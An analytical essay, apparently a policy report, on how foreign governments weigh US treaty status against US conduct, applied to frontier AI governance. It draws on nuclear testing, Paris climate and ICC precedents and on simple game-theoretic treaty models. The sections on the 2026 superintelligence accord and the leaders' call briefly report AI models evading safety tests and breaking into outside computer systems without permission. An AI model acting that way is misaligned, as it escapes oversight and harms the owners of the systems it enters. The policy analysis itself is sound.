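The Arms Control Association maintains that an explosive test would violate the United States' duty as a signatory. That depends on whether the duty still exists. Kimball (2025), who directs the association, notes that the administration has declared it will not seek the Senate's consent. A government lawyer could argue that this declaration ended the duty, although declining to ask the Senate is not quite the same as renouncing the treaty.

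The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimates that the United States would need at least 36 months to prepare a contained underground nuclear explosion. By that estimate, counting from Trump's order, testing could resume in late 2028 at the earliest, and Congress would have to fund it. Kimball proposes that the main nuclear powers use the interval to agree on ways to reassure one another about activity at their old test sites, which they could do without ratifying anything.

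### What could count as following an AI agreement

In the nuclear cases, presidents or Congress tied American conduct to an international limit. No administration has publicly promised to follow the Council of Europe's AI convention while ratification is pending. Where American practice matches the convention, the government has mostly adopted that practice for domestic reasons.

US practice is closest to the convention in the government's own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum on "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who receives a public benefit. Agencies must test these systems, assess their likely effects, ensure that people can oversee them and, where appropriate, offer a way to appeal. These requirements are close to the convention's main duties for public authorities. But agencies can grant waivers, the memorandum exempts national security systems,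 and a later administration can withdraw it.

Companies building frontier models operate under a mix of voluntary arrangements and state law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American member of the network of testing institutes, examines models before their release, under agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024. No federal statute requires a company to submit a model for testing.

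Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 led to another voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and others asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter describes a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Foreign governments cannot rely on the framework because they cannot read it.

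Executive orders are also easy to reverse. Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

State law imposes firmer requirements. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state can fine companies that don't comply. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Congress could override both laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

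The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the broadest of the voluntary arrangements. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Companies that train and deploy frontier models promise to monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. They must monitor for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that their models do not break into other systems. A separate internal team checks that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives all the reports.

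The clause about breaking into systems addresses a real problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering outside systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own incidents.

The accord nominally goes further than the Council of Europe convention because it covers how private companies train their models. But it creates no legal requirement, and Trump described it only as morally binding. The companies made the promises, and no foreign government participates.

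The accord also leaves the audits largely undefined. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair, since two companies could both report a successful audit after very different examinations.

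The signatories left room for binding rules. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified the steps, foreign governments could rely on a statute that a president could not repeal alone.

The table compares American practice with the convention's main duties and with steps that other governments have sought elsewhere.

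| Step | Who has asked for it | What the United States does | Legal form | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the effects of government AI on people's rights | Council of Europe convention | Agencies assess high-impact uses | White House memorandum | The president |
| Let people challenge decisions and complain | Council of Europe convention | Agencies offer appeals in some cases; older laws on fair procedure and discrimination also apply | Memorandum, statutes and the Constitution | The president for the memorandum; Congress for the statutes |
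| Address risks from private companies | Council of Europe convention | Six companies have promised controls; some states regulate developers | Voluntary accord and state law | Each company for its promise; states, Congress or courts for the laws |
| Report to the other parties on carrying out the treaty | Council of Europe convention | Nothing equivalent | None | Not applicable |
| Test frontier models for safety | Bletchley Declaration | CAISI tests some models before release | Voluntary agreements | The government or the company |
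| Report serious incidents involving frontier models | EU | California requires it of frontier developers | State law | California, Congress or courts |
| Define when a model's risks are severe | Ministers at the Seoul summit | No published national definition; companies set their own thresholds | None at federal level | Not applicable |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions | China, jointly with the United States in Lima | Longstanding military policy, which Congress endorsed in 2024 | Policy and a statutory statement of policy | The president for the practice; Congress for the statement |

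The United States therefore takes many of the steps in some form. The steps that bind frontier developers by law come mainly from state governments, which do not conduct American foreign policy. A president could not credibly offer California's law to China in return for similar Chinese rules, because the president cannot promise that California will keep it.

Other governments would also have trouble seeing whether the United States was complying. Soviet satellites could count American missile silos, and a seismometer in another country can detect a large underground explosion. Satellites can photograph an AI data centre, but the images don't show which model is being trained there or whether the company acted on a failed safety test. Without inspections or shared records, a foreign government would have to trust what American companies and agencies chose to publish.

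### The case for practice over paper

One argument for following an agreement without joining it is speed. The United States has observed a moratorium on nuclear tests since 1992, while the test ban treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. After the Senate rejected that treaty, the Acronym Institute observed growing interest in arms control without long negotiations and complicated treaties. The American and Soviet presidents had already set a precedent in 1991, when they announced matching cuts in nuclear weapons.

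Speed matters even more for AI because technical thresholds go out of date quickly. A government can revise its own rules as it learns. California's law, for instance, directs a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year.

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, explains that treaties make promises more credible because governments stake their national reputation on keeping them. Informal agreements give up some of that credibility but let governments avoid such a formal and visible pledge. A president who could never get 67 Senate votes for limits on training frontier models might still be willing to try them informally for a year.

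The best argument for relying on practice is that ratifying a treaty does not guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union was a party to the convention banning biological weapons and still ran a large secret programme to make them, as Russia's president admitted in 1992. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* includes that programme in the American list of Soviet violations. During the same years, the Soviet Union stayed within SALT II's limits on multiple-warhead missiles, even though no treaty in force required it to. A laboratory was much easier to hide than a missile silo, so whether the other side could observe a violation probably mattered more than whether the obligation was legally binding.

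In the same directive, the United States also complained about a radar at Krasnoyarsk, which it said violated a 1972 missile defence treaty that both countries had ratified. The Soviet government denied this for years, but in 1989 its foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the government agreed to dismantle it. It made no such admission about the SS-25. Gorbachev's wish for better relations explains much of the change, but in the radar dispute the Americans could also hold him to a binding text. Under SALT II, they had only the two governments' promises not to undercut an agreement that each side interpreted differently.

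## How other governments judge American status

A foreign ministry weighing an American promise on AI wants to know whether the president means it, whether Congress and the voters support it, and whether it will outlast the president. The promise's legal status is weak evidence on all three, because promises can have the same status for very different reasons.

The United States has signed but not ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, the Kyoto Protocol and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Votes in the 1990s left little doubt that the Senate opposed the first two. The Senate has not considered the AI convention, so the lack of ratification is almost no evidence of how much support it has in Congress. The signature shows that the Biden administration supported the convention in September 2024, but Trump's speeches are a much better guide to what he wants.

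Failure to ratify doesn't even show that most senators object. Only 34 of them were needed to stop the law of the sea convention.

### How far a reputation travels

Scholars disagree about whether a government that abandons one agreement will find it harder to make the next. Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, argues in *How International Law Works* (2008) that it will. He treats a state's reputation as other governments' estimate of how likely the state is to keep its legal promises. They revise the estimate as they watch the state keep or break those promises, and a state with a good reputation can get more in return for a promise. Guzman accepts that the estimate may vary between subjects, but he expects a breach in one subject to have some effect on the estimate in others.

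*Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones 2002) argues that a state has many reputations. On this account, breaching one agreement changes expectations only about others that the state values no more than the one it broke, and that become burdensome to keep for similar reasons. Other governments would then infer little from American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement about whether the US would maintain a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents, which costs almost nothing to run. They might infer more about whether it would keep to limits on training frontier models, if a president came to regard those limits as another burden on American industry.

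Declining to ratify a treaty breaks no promise, so on either account it should do less damage than violating one. A government could even protect its record by staying out of treaties it might not keep.

Other scholars doubt that past conduct matters much. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press found that leaders in the crises before the Second World War and over Berlin and Cuba judged their opponents' threats mainly by the opponents' present power and interests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had repeatedly let his deadlines over Berlin pass, yet American officials took him seriously in 1962, when Soviet nuclear forces had grown stronger. If Press is right, China would judge an American promise on AI by the size of the American lead and whether the promised limit serves American interests.

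In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises before the First World War, Jonathan Mercer argues that people tend to attribute unwelcome behaviour to character and welcome behaviour to circumstances. An ally that backs down can therefore get a reputation for weakness, while an ally that stands firm gets little credit because observers think it had no choice. If the same holds for treaties, allies would attribute an American withdrawal to unreliability and continued American participation to self-interest.

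But Mercer and Press studied threats made in military crises, which leaders had to judge within days or weeks. A promise about AI might have to hold for ten years, and a partner cannot know what American interests will be by then. Past behaviour seems to matter even in military disputes. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) found that countries that had backed down were more likely to be challenged again.

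### The Senate route as a signal

Lisa Martin, a political scientist, argues that a president can show seriousness about an agreement by submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. Getting 67 senators to approve a treaty takes time and political favours. A president who expects to keep the agreement for years may think this worth the trouble, while one who plans to drop it soon would rather make an executive agreement. The choice therefore gives other governments some evidence of how long the president intends to keep the agreement.

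Martin tested the idea in *The President and International Commitments* (2005), using American agreements from the 1980s and 1990s. Multilateral agreements were more likely to go to the Senate, which fits her argument if presidents value them more. She found little support for the usual alternative explanation, that presidents use executive agreements to get around a hostile Senate.

Her data show what presidents chose, not what foreign governments concluded from it. Presidents may also choose a form largely out of habit. Hathaway examined agreements from roughly the same period and found that the form depended mostly on the subject. Extradition treaties go to the Senate and trade agreements go through both houses, largely because earlier ones did. A partner government learns little about a president's seriousness from a form that the president's lawyers would have used anyway.

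The signal also depends on whether the president could win Senate approval. Suppose a partner initially sees a 50 percent chance that the president is serious. The table applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to two hypothetical Senates.

| | Winnable Senate | Nearly hopeless Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious presidents who would choose the Senate route | 60% | 10% |
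| Unserious presidents who would choose it | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that the president is serious, if the president chooses it | 75% | 83% |
| Chance that the president is serious, if the president avoids it | 33% | 48% |

If a president could win Senate approval for a treaty but doesn't seek it, a partner government's estimate that the president is serious drops from 50 to 33 percent. If approval is nearly hopeless, the estimate barely moves, because serious presidents would avoid the Senate too. A frontier AI treaty would probably be closer to the hopeless case today, so other governments should infer little about the president's intentions from the choice of an executive agreement or a political commitment. They would still have reason to worry about the next president.

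### What publics think and what governments do

Survey evidence on American reliability mostly reflects views of presidents and politics. Across twelve countries the Pew Research Center polled in 2020 and 2021, the median share of people with confidence in the American president rose from 17 percent under Trump to 75 percent under Biden. The United States had rejoined the Paris Agreement by then, but its overall treaty record had hardly changed.

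The recovery was limited. In the same 2021 survey of sixteen publics, a median of only 11 percent called the United States a very reliable partner, while 56 percent called it "somewhat reliable". Confidence fell again after Trump's return. Pew's 2025 survey of 24 countries found that a median of 34 percent had confidence in him.

An experiment by the political scientist Rachel Myrick bears more directly on how long promises last. In *The Reputational Consequences of Polarization for American Foreign Policy* (2022), she prompted some British respondents to think about partisan division in the United States and compared their answers with those of other respondents. The prompt made people more pessimistic about US-British relations. It affected their long-term expectations more than their views of immediate cooperation, as one would expect if they were worried about the next election. But the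 experiment did not test the effect of Senate approval of an agreement, and members of the public may reason differently from diplomats.

Reputations can attach to leaders as well as to countries. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018) found in survey experiments that whether a reputation attaches to the leader depends on how much influence people think the leader has. An agreement that rests on a president's word alone should therefore lose more credibility when that president leaves office than an agreement with broad support in Congress.

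Governments often keep relying on the United States while their citizens and officials complain about it. In 2025, 59 percent of Canadians told Pew that the United States was the greatest threat to their country, and 55 percent named it their most important ally. Denmark spent much of that year resisting Trump's demands for Greenland. It chose a Franco-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot in September, then announced in October that it would buy sixteen more American F-35 fighters. Buying weapons differs from joining a treaty, and Denmark had few good alternatives to the F-35. Press makes roughly the same point, that a government can distrust a partner and still need it.

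### China's reply on the law of the sea

China has made more use of American non-membership than most governments have. In July 2016, when the State Department urged China to respect the arbitrators' ruling on the South China Sea, foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang replied that the United States told others to obey the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea while refusing to ratify it. Chinese officials have repeatedly made the same argument since.

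American leaders have admitted that failing to ratify treaties hurts the United States. In a 2014 speech at West Point, President Obama said the country could not try to resolve problems in the South China Sea while its Senate refused to approve the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

There is little sign that American non-membership determines what China does at sea, though the reply is a good debating point. China rejected the ruling even though it is a party to the convention, and it would have had the same interest in the disputed waters if the Senate had approved the convention in 1994.

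The Philippines, which brought a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, still cooperates with the United States, which has not joined the convention. In February 2023 the Philippine government gave American forces access to four more military bases. It wanted ships and aircraft nearby, and they were no less useful because the United States was not a member. Putin, however, cited the American failure to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty when Russia withdrew its own ratification.

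### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Washington, a group of leaders published a joint statement on frontier AI organised by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

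The leaders were reacting to recent incidents in which AI systems had got around safety tests and broken into real computer systems. They made three requests:

- Companies should develop open safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
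- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI models cross certain thresholds of capability.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the leaders' appeal as a call for binding safety measures, which makes it sound firmer than it is. The leaders didn't propose a treaty, set any thresholds or specify who would make testing mandatory. They also didn't ask for a pause or slowdown in development.

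Neither the United States nor China signed the 22-country call for international oversight of AI, and its text doesn't mention either country. Britain, France, Japan, India, Italy and Poland were also missing at the launch, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). These absences are hard to interpret. France, for example, was hardly siding with Washington against international oversight, since it had been pressing the UN Security Council to discuss AI and security that same week.

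The organisers were more open about the United States in interviews. Stubb told Politico that he wanted the United States and China to join, and that some form of safeguard would serve both their interests. He favoured a new UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wanted to leave the form open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it was tied to the UN. *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, a report on the interview by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, took this concern as a reference to Trump. Støre suggested that the G7 and G20 might take up the issue because they are more focused than the UN.

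Støre was blunter with the Wall Street Journal, saying that he hears Trump argue that "the only thing that matters is beating China in the competition" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). Other leaders and their aides told the newspaper that the United States was reluctant to address the risks of a technology that supports its stock market and growth. Within ten minutes of a text message from Støre, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had agreed to join the call. Carney has proposed a global body for "technology stability".

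Others put it more gently. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports that when the broadcaster NRK asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change, he conceded the question was fair. But he saw no alternative to diplomacy when a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier.

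In these interviews, Stubb and Støre objected to American policy but did not complain that the United States has not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention. That complaint would have been awkward for almost every signatory, because only the European Commission had ratified it.

The United States responded within two days. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", and Kratsios, his science adviser, warned the Security Council that talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance". The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) observed that the institution the leaders had asked for in their third request sounded much like what Trump was rejecting.

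American companies gave the same audience a different impression. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN that governments accountable to their people should shape the most important decisions about AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. A foreign government estimating support for an agreement within the US could reasonably count these speeches as evidence, since company opposition would be one of the main obstacles to it.

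### What China, Europe and India say about American policy

China didn't sign the call either, but it was more supportive of a global framework. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that governments should agree on one "at an early date". He also attacked Pax Silica, an American programme to make supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China, as an attempt to force countries to pick sides. He was criticising what the United States does with its technology. China had not signed the Council of Europe convention and would have gained little by bringing up American treaty status.

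The European Commission worries about acting alone. In early September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and senior officials discussed whether tighter AI rules would do economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. They reached no final conclusion, according to Antena 3's *Legea AI a UE, depășită după doar doi ani*, a Romanian account of a New York Times report. The Times report, based on more than twenty interviews, found that many countries were waiting for the United States and China to lead through their own policies.

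India's absence from the call reflects its preference for light regulation at home more than how much it trusts the United States.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He argued that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing existing European rules and laws against hacking, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported. If American prosecutors took a company to court after its models broke into other systems, foreign governments would learn more about American intentions than they would if the US signed another agreement.

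### Whether status or conduct counts for more

In most decisions, rival governments seem to give American conduct and power more weight than legal status, which they use in arguments. The Soviet response to SALT II is an important exception. Moscow matched American restraint under the unratified treaty, but it wanted a treaty in force before it gave up weapons it already had. China might similarly agree to talks and an incident channel on the basis of American conduct, but insist on a firmer commitment before limiting its own frontier models.

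Allies also watch American conduct, but they have more reason to care how long it will last. An ally that builds its AI rules around American cooperation needs that cooperation to continue under the next president. Approval by Congress would help reassure such an ally, but much less than it would have before allies saw presidents leave agreements their predecessors had joined.

Status matters most to courts and treaty bodies, which have to apply rules about membership. For instance, the South China Sea arbitrators refused to admit a US observer because the United States had not joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, even though it followed the convention's navigation rules.

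On AI, foreign governments may give more weight to US legal status than they do in other fields, because they can observe so little of what the US does. Ratification alone wouldn't solve this, since a party to an agreement can also cheat in secret. A suspicious government would value ratification most if it came with a right to inspect.

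## Whether other states join and comply when the United States stays out

There are three ways that US absence from an agreement can affect whether other governments join it and comply with it.

When the United States stays out of an agreement, other countries' restraint can be worth less. If European companies stop training a dangerous kind of model while American companies continue, Europeans make a sacrifice and still face most of the danger. The US absence can also give an excuse to governments that never much wanted limits. But it can spur other governments to continue without the United States, either to preserve the agreement or because they see a chance to lead. Jessica Green, a political scientist interviewed for Duck of Minerva's *Duck Forum on Paris Withdrawal* in 2017, expected the American exit from the Paris climate agreement to unify the other major emitters, though she conceded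 that it might embolden some laggards.

### Agreements that have to enforce themselves

No higher authority can make a state join a treaty or comply with it. The economist Scott Barrett therefore argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a treaty has to be "self-enforcing", meaning that its members must find it in their own interest to stay.

*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains how, in theory, an agreement on infectious disease can hold without an outside enforcer. Members do more when another country joins and less when one leaves. A country that leaves therefore loses some of the others' effort, although the remaining members also hurt themselves by doing less. The agreement is stable when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

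Barrett concluded that agreements of this kind can attract many members when there is little to gain from cooperating. Only a few countries join when there is a lot to gain, because the temptation to leave the work to others is also large.

A treaty could punish members that break its rules, but a country can avoid the punishment by never joining. Barrett therefore argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance (*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, 2008). Trade restrictions might do both, though he warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. *Earth stewardship* notes that it worked partly because its members threatened to restrict trade with non-members.

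### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a treaty limits how companies train frontier AI models. Covering all the world's frontier computing would be worth 100 to each state, and partial coverage would be worth proportionally less. Membership costs each state 40, including lost business and inspections. States outside the treaty pay nothing but get the same safety benefit. The United States holds 70 percent of the computing.

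If every state except the United States joins, the treaty covers 30 percent. Each member gains 30, gives up 40 and ends up 10 worse off. If the United States joins too, each member gains 100, gives up 40 and ends up 60 better off.

But American membership doesn't remove the incentive to stay outside. If everyone else joins, a state with 2 percent of the computing gets a benefit of 98 without joining. Joining would add only 2 to that benefit and cost the state 40. The same reasoning applies to every state with less than 40 percent of the computing. If they all follow it, the United States is the only member, with a net gain of 30, while every other state gets a benefit of 70 at no cost.

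That outcome looks odd because in practice the United States is often the country that stays out. The example's main flaw is that it gives every state the same cost, when the country with the most frontier developers would probably give up far more than the others. In this example, the United States would refuse to join on its own if its cost were above 70.

Countries without such companies lose little by joining. If their cost is below 30, they gain overall from a treaty that covers every country except the United States. This may help explain why Andorra, Iceland and San Marino signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature.

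The assumed American share is close to the best public estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset in March 2025, and China about 15 percent. If the American share were 75 percent, the other members would be 15 worse off without the United States, rather than 10.

The figure rests on a dataset that covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and Chinese facilities are harder to find. The dataset also assigned computers to countries by location, so an American-run data centre in the Gulf did not count as American. Companies have built a great deal more since the data were collected.

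The benefit of partial coverage also may not be proportional to the share of computing covered. An agreement covering 30 percent of computing could do almost nothing to reduce the danger if most of it comes from the leading company and that company is in the other 70 percent. It could help more than assumed in the example if the main danger comes from careless smaller developers.

### Naming the states that must join

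A treaty can reduce free-riding if it enters into force only after certain states have ratified it. The table gives China's net result if China holds 15 percent of the computing power, the United States is willing to join, and no other state joins.

| China's choice | No special clause | Treaty requires both the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 85 − 40 = 45 | 85 − 40 = 45 |
| Stay out | 70 | 0 |

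The clause makes joining the better choice for China, because there is no treaty if China stays out. Without the clause, China would do better by staying out and benefiting from American restraint. The small states can still free-ride, but this matters less because they together hold only 15 percent of the computing power.

Drafters could require every state that has any frontier computing to ratify the treaty before it takes effect, which would remove the temptation for any of them to stay out. But each of these states could then block the treaty by not ratifying it, as some have done with the nuclear test ban, which has a similar requirement.

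The clause also works only if governments would really let the treaty fail. If China refused, the United States would still gain 30 by going ahead alone, so it might agree to drop the clause. If China expected this, it would have good reason to hold out. The other states would find it easier to stand firm against an American refusal, because going ahead without the United States would leave each of them worse off.

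*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that almost all international environmental treaties need a minimum number of ratifications to enter into force, but that little is known about how well this encourages cooperation. This requirement does not ensure that the important countries join. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, can enter into force without the United States or China.

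Clauses that set a minimum membership for a treaty to take effect also do nothing to keep a country in. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not normally end just because its membership later falls below that minimum. To take effect, the Paris Agreement needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's emissions. American membership helped it meet those requirements in October 2016, and it stayed in force when the United States left.

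### The response to the American exits from Paris

President Trump announced the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 1 June 2017. The agreement's notice rules delayed the withdrawal until 4 November 2020, and President Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

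No other country had left the Paris Agreement by then, although some researchers had expected departures after the United States first announced its withdrawal. *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, 2020) reviews the early literature and cites a forecast that Türkiye, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia were the most likely to defect.

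Türkiye had signed the Paris Agreement but not ratified it when the United States announced its withdrawal. In July 2017 President Erdoğan said that the American decision made his parliament less likely to approve the agreement. Parliament approved it in October 2021, eight months after the United States returned. But Türkiye had complained for years that it could not get climate finance, and it received promises of loans at about the time it ratified, so the American exit was probably more an excuse for the delay than the cause of it.

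In January 2025 Indonesia's climate envoy asked why his country should comply with the Paris Agreement if the United States would not, but Indonesia stayed in and submitted a new target that year. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, called his delegates home from the UN climate talks a week after Trump's election in 2024 and considered leaving the agreement.

Some countries weakened their targets without leaving the Paris Agreement. In December 2020 Brazil kept the same percentage cut for 2030 but recalculated its baseline emissions upwards, which let it emit more. Mexico made a similar change, which a Mexican court suspended. Brazil's president at the time, Jair Bolsonaro, was hostile to climate policy for his own reasons, so it is hard to attribute Brazil's weaker target to the US withdrawal.

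Other governments strengthened their climate pledges as the United States left the Paris Agreement. China announced in September 2020 that it would aim for carbon neutrality before 2060. Japan and South Korea set 2050 as their target date the following month, and in December the EU raised its 2030 target from a 40 percent cut in emissions to at least 55 percent.

The response to the second withdrawal has been less encouraging. Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets. China later promised to cut its emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. This was its first target for an absolute reduction, but many analysts considered it too low. Governments were also dealing with wars, energy prices and trade disputes, so the effect of the American exit is hard to isolate.

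After the United States first announced its exit, *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement* argued that leaving would not undermine other countries' pledges, because domestic politics drives them. The lack of other departures fits this argument, but it is fairly weak evidence. The targets are not binding, so a government that loses interest can stay in the agreement and do less.

### Simulating the damage

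*The Consequences of Unilateral Withdrawals from the Paris Agreement* (2019) used modeling to estimate that an American exit would eliminate more than a third of the world's planned emissions cuts if other countries did not compensate for it. The lost American cuts accounted for 31.8 percent of the planned total. Another 6.4 percent came from "leakage", which happens when limits in some countries make fuel cheaper and production more attractive in a country without them.

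Sælen and colleagues instead asked how other governments' targets might change over time. Their simulation has 162 actors, counting the EU as one. Every five years, each actor sets a new emissions target based on what it was willing to do anyway and what it believes the others have promised and delivered. A "reciprocity" setting determines how strongly it responds to the others. At 0.5, an actor that thinks the others have raised their cuts by one percentage point becomes willing to raise its own by half a point.

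The researchers compared three cases:

- The United States stays in the agreement.
- It leaves for one presidential term, and its cuts start four years late.
- It leaves for two consecutive terms, and its cuts start ten years late.

The simulation covered more than a million combinations of settings, and very few runs kept warming below 2°C in any of the cases. When countries could not weaken their targets, 0.64 percent of runs stayed within the more generous estimate of permitted emissions if the United States stayed in, 0.33 percent if it was out for one term, and 0.12 percent if it was out for two. When countries could weaken their targets, the figures were 0.47, 0.23 and 0.08 percent.

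In the simulation, the American exit affects American emissions first. Other countries respond slowly because they set targets years in advance. In the more optimistic runs, from about 2040, the exit reduces emissions cuts more in the rest of the world than in the United States. With reciprocity set to zero, the exit has no effect on other countries' targets.

The percentages are not probabilities, because the scenarios are not all equally likely, as Sælen told Carbon Brief for *Four more years of Donald Trump could 'delay global emissions cuts'*. The two-term case also differs from what happened, since the United States returned for four years between Trump's terms.

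The model also excludes negative reciprocity, so no country in the simulation can do more because the United States does less. This limitation is more important for judging how countries respond to American absence. The results therefore show how much damage an exit could do if governments follow one another's example, but not whether governments actually do so.

### Whether the public wants to retaliate

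A government may find it easier to abandon its own limits if voters resent keeping rules that Americans ignore. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2014) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries about climate cooperation. They found little support for limiting fossil fuels only if other countries did the same, and much more for linking climate to other issues, for instance by imposing economic sanctions on heavy polluters. People were more willing to punish a country if it was violating a treaty, which suggests that a country that never joined would attract less anger.

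Later surveys had more mixed results. *Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022) reported experiments in China and the United States in which other countries' behaviour affected support for climate policy only in some circumstances. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, a set of experiments in ten large emitters, a foreign government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy only if the pledge was unconditional. If that holds for AI, a promise to limit training only if other countries do would win over fewer foreign voters than limits already in place.

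All this research is about climate, where people have had decades to form a view. Voters might be less patient about AI if they thought a rival country was gaining a military advantage.

### The International Criminal Court

The United States stayed out of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, and campaigned against the court's power over Americans. President Clinton signed the court's treaty, the Rome Statute, on 31 December 2000. The following year Senator Jesse Helms urged the Bush administration to "un-sign" it, in a speech quoted in *The ICC and Non-party States*. On 6 May 2002 the administration notified the UN that the United States did not intend to become a party and had no obligations arising from its signature.

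The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court reached the 60 ratifications it needed and entered into force in July 2002 without the United States. In *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, Simmons (2009) points out that more than half of the world's states joined within eight years of the first ratification, in 1999, despite opposition from the United States, Russia, China and India. Simmons argues that some governments, especially after civil wars, used membership to convince their own people that they would not return to atrocities. These governments benefit from joining even if the United States does not.

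The United States asked governments to promise not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. A law of August 2002 threatened to cut military aid to the court's members unless they signed such an agreement, but exempted NATO countries and some other allies. In July 2003 the administration suspended aid to 35 countries. By May 2005 it had signed 100 agreements, including many with members of the court.

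In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why* (2007), the political scientist Judith Kelley studied which states signed and which refused. She found that American power and the threatened sanctions explain some of the signatures, but only part of the pattern. Many of the governments that refused emphasised the moral value of the court. States with a strong domestic rule of law emphasised the importance of keeping a commitment they had made.

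Kelley's result bears on an old question in the study of compliance, which is whether treaties change how countries behave or only attract those that would have behaved that way anyway. She argues that commitments both screen out unwilling countries and constrain the ones that join. The American campaign helps to test this because it gave members a new reason to compromise after they had joined. But countries with a strong rule of law may differ in other ways, such as wealth, that also make it easier to refuse.

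Some poor countries refused too. Cotton examined seven African states that were willing to lose American military and economic aid rather than sign.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Barrett's theory is least discouraging when a few countries matter most, as with frontier AI. A treaty between the United States and China would cover most of the computing power, and each would know that leaving could end the other's restraint. But if either stays out, no coalition of smaller states can replace it. Climate research found a milder version of this problem. *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump* (Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues, 2017) modelled small groups of countries that cooperate on emissions and found that the lack of American leadership significantly limited them.

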